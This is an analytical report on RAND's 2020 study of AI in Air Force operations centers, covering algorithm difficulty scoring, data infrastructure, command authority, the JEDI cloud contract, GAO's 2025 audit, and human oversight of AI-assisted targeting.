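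Walsh and colleagues' chess example shows a bigger problem with the scores. Alpha-beta pruning, a classical search method that skips moves that cannot affect the choice, scored 85 for chess. AlphaZero is the stronger player but scored 33, with zeros for explainability and assuredness. Walsh and colleagues explain that their method is meant for real-world uses, where people need to understand and check the software. When they raised the stakes of chess from 0 to 4, the scores rose to 149 for alpha-beta pruning and 61 for AlphaZero.

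The formula adds points for every difficulty in the problem, so the same algorithm gets a higher score on a harder task even though it hasn't improved. An analyst can use the scores to compare two algorithms for the attack plan, but not to decide whether the Air Force should automate attack planning before assessment. The authors acknowledge other limits too, including that they gave all 36 pairs equal weight and that a problem's characteristics may change with the situation, for instance when a commander loses the initiative.

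The problem ratings are a better guide to which process is harder, though adding them up is crude. Planning for Tomahawk missiles has the lowest total of the ten command processes, at 14, and nuclear retargeting has the highest, at 27. Operational assessment totals 18, the same as the attack plan and a little below the average of about 21, which mildly supports the 2020 team's hunch that assessment is ripe for AI. But assessment is the only one of the ten with a 4 for incomplete information, and software cannot measure the effect of a strike that nobody observed. Reallocating surveillance assets, which is close to the replanning that the 2020 team considered well developed, totals 21.

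Difficulty does not measure a candidate's value. To assess value, Walsh and colleagues propose measures of effectiveness in five groups: decision quality, situational awareness, timeliness, survivability and lethality, and resource use. They explain why no standard set will fit every mission. The ratio of enemy to friendly losses, for example, is meaningless in disaster relief. This makes a single ranking across RAND's three vignettes difficult even in principle, because a tool that helps destroy a missile launcher and a tool that helps evacuate families have no common measure of success. The Air Force could more easily rank tools within each mission and then decide openly how much each mission counts.

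Developers were collecting little of the evidence needed to rank the candidates. Walsh and colleagues examined 241 metrics from 30 DARPA programs announced between 2014 and 2020. Most measured technical performance, especially accuracy. The team found that too few measured whether the software improved a mission's results or would work in a real headquarters.

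## What must be in place before the tools can work

By 2019, decades of military research had put few new command-and-control technologies into the AOCs, and Lingel and colleagues found that none of these technologies involved AI. One reason was that anything new was difficult to connect to a center's existing systems. The standard AOC setup has more than 40 applications spread over three to ten networks, and the two most widely installed, a chat program and office software, have no interfaces with the rest.

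The team's recommendations are therefore mostly about what the tools depend on. The team groups these conditions into three "enablers": the command structure, data and algorithms.

### Three enablers and a loop

The command structure covers how the Air Force organizes, trains and equips the people who run operations. Open questions in 2020 included which powers a commander can delegate to each level, and how a force would move from centralized to distributed control and back. Data covers what the centers save, how they label it, and where they store and process it.

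For algorithms, much of the problem was getting finished tools into service. Kessel Run's software platform had a standing security approval for secret-level systems, so anything built on it could go into an AOC quickly. Other developers faced a slow approval process involving many parties who had little incentive to help. DARPA's RSPACE program had built planning tools for the AOC, but the Air Force could not field them unless Kessel Run rewrote them for its platform. Lingel and colleagues wanted the Air Force to consider giving other platforms the same standing approval.

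The repeated exercises that the team wanted for each mission concept also connect the three enablers. The first exercise produces a list of requirements for each enabler. Once the Air Force has at least partly met some of them, it tries the concept again, and the results confirm, refine or replace the requirements and may also change the concept. Suppose a first exercise on the air-defense mission shows that Army rocket crews need a launcher's coordinates within five minutes. The Air Force builds software that delivers them in one minute, but the next exercise shows that permission to fire takes 20 minutes. The Air Force should then change who can give permission, because even faster software would make little difference.

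The Pentagon has since run a similar loop, the Global Information Dominance Experiments. According to GAO, about every three months the Pentagon's digital and AI office tests ways of combining live data, building on the previous results each time. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that tools from one event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This self-reported figure measures volume, not accuracy. GAO also found that organizations running such experiments had not shared their lessons widely, so some units may be working on problems that others have already solved.

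### Coordinates copied by hand

On the operations floor, Lingel and colleagues saw many airmen typing in information that already existed in digital form. In their example, targeting staff combine coordinates classified as secret with top-secret information in a single file. The file takes the highest classification of anything in it, so it has to stay on a top-secret network. Staff on the operations floor are allowed to see the coordinates, but they work on the secret network and cannot open the file. Somebody therefore has to read the coordinates from one terminal and type them into another. The team gives no error rate for this copying, but one wrong digit in the minutes of a latitude moves the point by at least 1.85 kilometers.

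The team's solution is a "data lake", a central store that keeps data in their original form. The coordinates would stay there as a separate item with a "secret" tag. One automated pipeline would send them to the operations floor over the secret network, and another would send the top-secret information only to people cleared for it. The operations floor could then still get the original coordinates after they had been combined with the top-secret information.

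This only works if the tags are right. If someone tags a top-secret item as secret, the pipeline could quickly send it to people who should not have it. Lingel and colleagues also warn that the connections within a data lake create potential cyber vulnerabilities. An intruder might reach many databases instead of a single isolated one, or change coordinates that several tools use. They call for integrity checks and safeguards against undetected intrusion, but do not weigh the added risk against the time saved.

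Other useful data was never saved or was later deleted. Kessel Run's first application, Chainsaw, helps staff plan aerial refueling and was the unit's most-used tool, but it did not save the data that passed through it. With a record of what planners did, developers might have been able to build a nearly autonomous tool that suggests refueling plans. Staff also deleted old files whenever their shared drives filled up. The team advises saving everything, including drafts and chat logs, because storage is cheap and nobody can predict what data future tools will need.

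Saving everything would not be enough to produce good training data. Data scientists spend most of their time cleaning data, and a pipeline can automate only the cleaning steps that someone has already worked out. Routine refueling records would also reflect how planners work in peacetime or against insurgents, who pose little threat to tankers. Lingel and colleagues suggest adding data from simulations and exercises but acknowledge that simulated data may not apply to real operations.

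### Four limits that AI leaves in place

The team argues that even if the Air Force solved its data problems, four other obstacles would limit multidomain operations. The first is authority. A regional commander may want a cyberattack to accompany an air strike but have no power to order the cyberattack. Cyber Command and Strategic Command do not intend to transfer control of their units to regional commanders, and the law may prevent it. The two commands can provide support instead, but the regional commander may have no control over their priorities. Even if software could recommend the ideal combination in seconds, the commander would still have to wait for another headquarters to agree.

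Planning timelines also differ. After a cyber unit has broken into a network, getting permission to use a particular tool can take weeks. Changing a satellite's priorities can take hours or longer. Some conflicts are more ordinary, such as an AOC briefing held during the cyber center's shift change. Scheduling software might resolve that conflict, but someone would still have to compromise on timing.

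Each AOC has also adapted to its own region. If Cyber Command changed its procedures to work better with the center in Hawaii, the change might not help the center responsible for the Middle East and could make things worse there. Developers would have to adjust automated scheduling and negotiation for each combination of organizations, and the Air Force's 13 centers alone form 78 pairs.

Communications are fragile too. Much of the military's long-distance traffic uses leased channels on commercial satellites, which an enemy could jam or destroy. Planners already worry about getting plans from Hawaii to units in Guam, Japan and the Philippines. Spreading command over more sites makes the loss of any one site less serious but makes the sites depend more on the links between them.

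Lingel and colleagues write that these issues should be resolved before further progress is possible. That seems too strong, since Central Command reported large gains from better data sharing while such problems remained. But those gains do not show that the same tools would work against China, which could attack the networks. Authority is probably the hardest of the four to fix with technology. For example, GAO notes that the United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan but cannot put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

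### How far to distribute command

The 2020 team thought the single large AOC was unlikely to be the command structure of the future. A major reason was its vulnerability to attack. The team wanted the Air Force to compare alternatives in wargames and keep the structure flexible. AI could help smaller sites by generating courses of action or predicting which forces would be ready.

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI favors centralized or decentralized command. They recommend that the US military look for uses of AI that take advantage of "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains that they recommend this because the main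 constraint on command is information, not thinking power. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

The two studies are compatible, but the argument from information would apply even if the headquarters were bombproof. It also creates some tension with the 2020 data plan, because a better shared data store gives headquarters more information about the front and so strengthens the case for central control. But in a major war, units would probably lose their connections at times. Lingel and colleagues partly allow for this by sending cleaned data from the cloud to local databases at each AOC. Smaller command sites would also need copies, which would start to go out of date as soon as the link failed.

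The 2026 study also casts doubt on the value of more data. The 2020 team expected AI to work better with more data, as long as none of it was corrupted. According to ScienceBlog, the later study expects militaries to use AI to coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic, so a capable enemy would deliberately feed false information into the system.

### Who was to do what

Lingel and colleagues divided the work among Air Force organizations:

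| Organization | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Air Force Warfighting Integration Center | Explore mission concepts in wargames; compare command structures; prioritize algorithms; keep the whole effort to one strategy |
| Air Combat Command | Help compare command structures, then plan the organization, training and equipment |
| Chief Data Office | Set data standards; make sure that centers save and tag their data and have enough storage |
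| Chief Information Office | Help balance security against access; help test whether data practices will work in the cloud |
| Knowledge Management Capabilities Working Group | Identify data sources with the AOCs; help them apply the data policy |
| Acquisition office | Choose or create an organization to oversee all the application projects |
| 605th Test and Evaluation Squadron | Test the chosen command structure; collect users' feedback on tools |

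The team acknowledges that the problems extend beyond the Air Force. None of these organizations can give a regional commander authority over Cyber Command's units. The team also says that solving such problems generally takes sustained investment by top leaders through several changes of personnel, but its public recommendations include no deadlines, costs or measures of success.

### The cloud contract that fell through

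Part of the advice on data relied on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned commercial cloud for the entire Pentagon. Microsoft had won the contract in 2019, and Amazon was challenging the award when RAND published its report. Lingel and colleagues expected the Air Force to adopt the winner's cloud and thought it might replace any cloud service the Air Force bought in the meantime. They advised the Air Force to keep investing in cloud computing but to align its investments with JEDI. They favored a single cloud because about 500 separate cloud projects across the Pentagon were making data harder to combine.

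The Pentagon canceled the $10 billion JEDI cloud contract in July 2021 after several years of wrangling (Nix and Capaccio, 2021, *Pentagon discards $10 billion cloud deal awarded to Microsoft, Amazon*). Its official statement named JADC2 as one of the efforts that had increased the need for cloud services at all three classification levels (Intelligence Community News, *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*). Google, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft all won places on the replacement, the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, in December 2022 (DefenseScoop). Orders have since passed $3.9 billion, and an official said the Air Force was still joining the contract (MeriTalk, *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*). By 2026 the Pentagon was planning a follow-on called the Unified Cloud Marketplace (AFCEA, *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*).

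The 2020 team was therefore wrong about the contract, but most of its data advice does not depend on that contract. Standard formats, security tags and saved files are useful on any cloud, and they matter more with four suppliers than with one. The Pentagon has also moved away from a single data store. Officials told GAO that the department would instead connect data held in separate systems. The coordinates in RAND's example could still reach the right people, provided those systems use compatible tags and interfaces.

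### What the auditors found in 2025

In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or track its progress. The department had started the effort in 2019 and created a team to coordinate it in January 2020. It requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal year 2025. The coordinating team had produced a strategy, an implementation plan and several other documents, but officials at several combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations, could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort. Air Force officials and some at the commands said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

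The auditors saw some improvement. In October 2024 the coordinating team listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, which gave the services a clearer target. But operations centers still relied largely on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts manually move data between systems, much as they did in the 2020 example. Transferring data across classification levels caused some of the longest delays, according to officials, and the coordinating team had no authority to fix this problem.

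GAO recommended a framework with clear investment guidance and a way to track progress, a system for sharing lessons from experiments, and a department-wide effort to identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two. It partly agreed with the first and said the Secretary of Defense could judge progress through an existing process for managing groups of related capabilities. GAO replied that this process could largely meet its recommendation once it matured, but the Pentagon had not yet fully applied it to CJADC2.

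The audit shows that five years after the RAND report, the Pentagon lacked the kind of overall direction that Lingel and colleagues had wanted for the Air Force. The audit covers the whole department, so it doesn't show whether the Air Force followed RAND's advice.

### Trust and human oversight

In their summary, Lingel and colleagues want decisionmakers "on the loop", overseeing an automated process and able to interrupt it. In a later chapter, they more cautiously say that AI can be limited to recommendations "for now", with a decisionmaker "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each action. Algorithms can then gradually take control of more tasks as explanations of AI's outputs improve. The two passages are consistent if being on the loop is the eventual goal. The team does not say how good an explanation must be, or who would decide that a tool is ready for more control.

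The team considers explanations important because AOC staff often said they did not trust AI. A neural network can have millions of parameters, so it is hard to see why it produced a particular answer. Researchers had made the most progress in explaining answers about images, where they could show which areas influenced the answer. The team also writes that training should give operators "appropriately calibrated trust", meaning they rely on a system only as much as is warranted. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make them trust the system too much.

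Staff may also lose skills as they gradually hand tasks over to AI. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) warn that this could happen to analysts in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of how the Air Force interprets intelligence. Two of them, Mary Lee and Li Ang Zhang, also worked on the 2020 report. Planners could lose skills too. Someone who oversees automated planning has to recognize a bad plan, and people learn to do that partly by making plans themselves. The 2020 team expected automation to give staff more time to assess and plan, but the tools in the DASH experiments do some of the planning too. Warren and colleagues recommend a plan to limit the loss of skills, which could include special datasets for training analysts.

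The number of decisions also affects how well people can review them. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. With 50 reviewers on duty at all times, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention, so reviewers would have little chance of catching a mistake even if a human approved every strike.

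The war in Iran that began in February 2026 has made this concern more pressing. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and AI helped them combine intelligence, prioritize targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The military's AI tools include Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a May 2024 award to Palantir that expanded Maven's sensor fusion and threat detection across the combatant commands. Project Maven predates the 2020 report, in which Lingel and colleagues cite it as an example of computer vision.

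Press reports attribute a strike on a school in Minab to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It remains unclear what part, if any, the software played and how carefully people checked the target.

If over-reliance on AI did contribute, and a person had approved the strike, then the arrangement the 2020 team considered cautious was not enough. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a better explanation of the software's reasoning might not have helped either, because the explanation would have relied on the same information. Warren and colleagues advise analysts to learn the limits of an AI system's data so they can anticipate its errors. That advice is more useful against this kind of failure.

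The 2020 data plan does not deal well with out-of-date records. Lingel and colleagues write that an organized catalog and pipelines can assure decisionmakers that their data are free of corruption. But a pipeline that stops when data arrive in an unexpected format may still pass a correctly formatted record that is years out of date. Saving everything would also keep more old records in the system. The tags would need to show when someone last verified each item, and someone would have to recheck old items before a strike.
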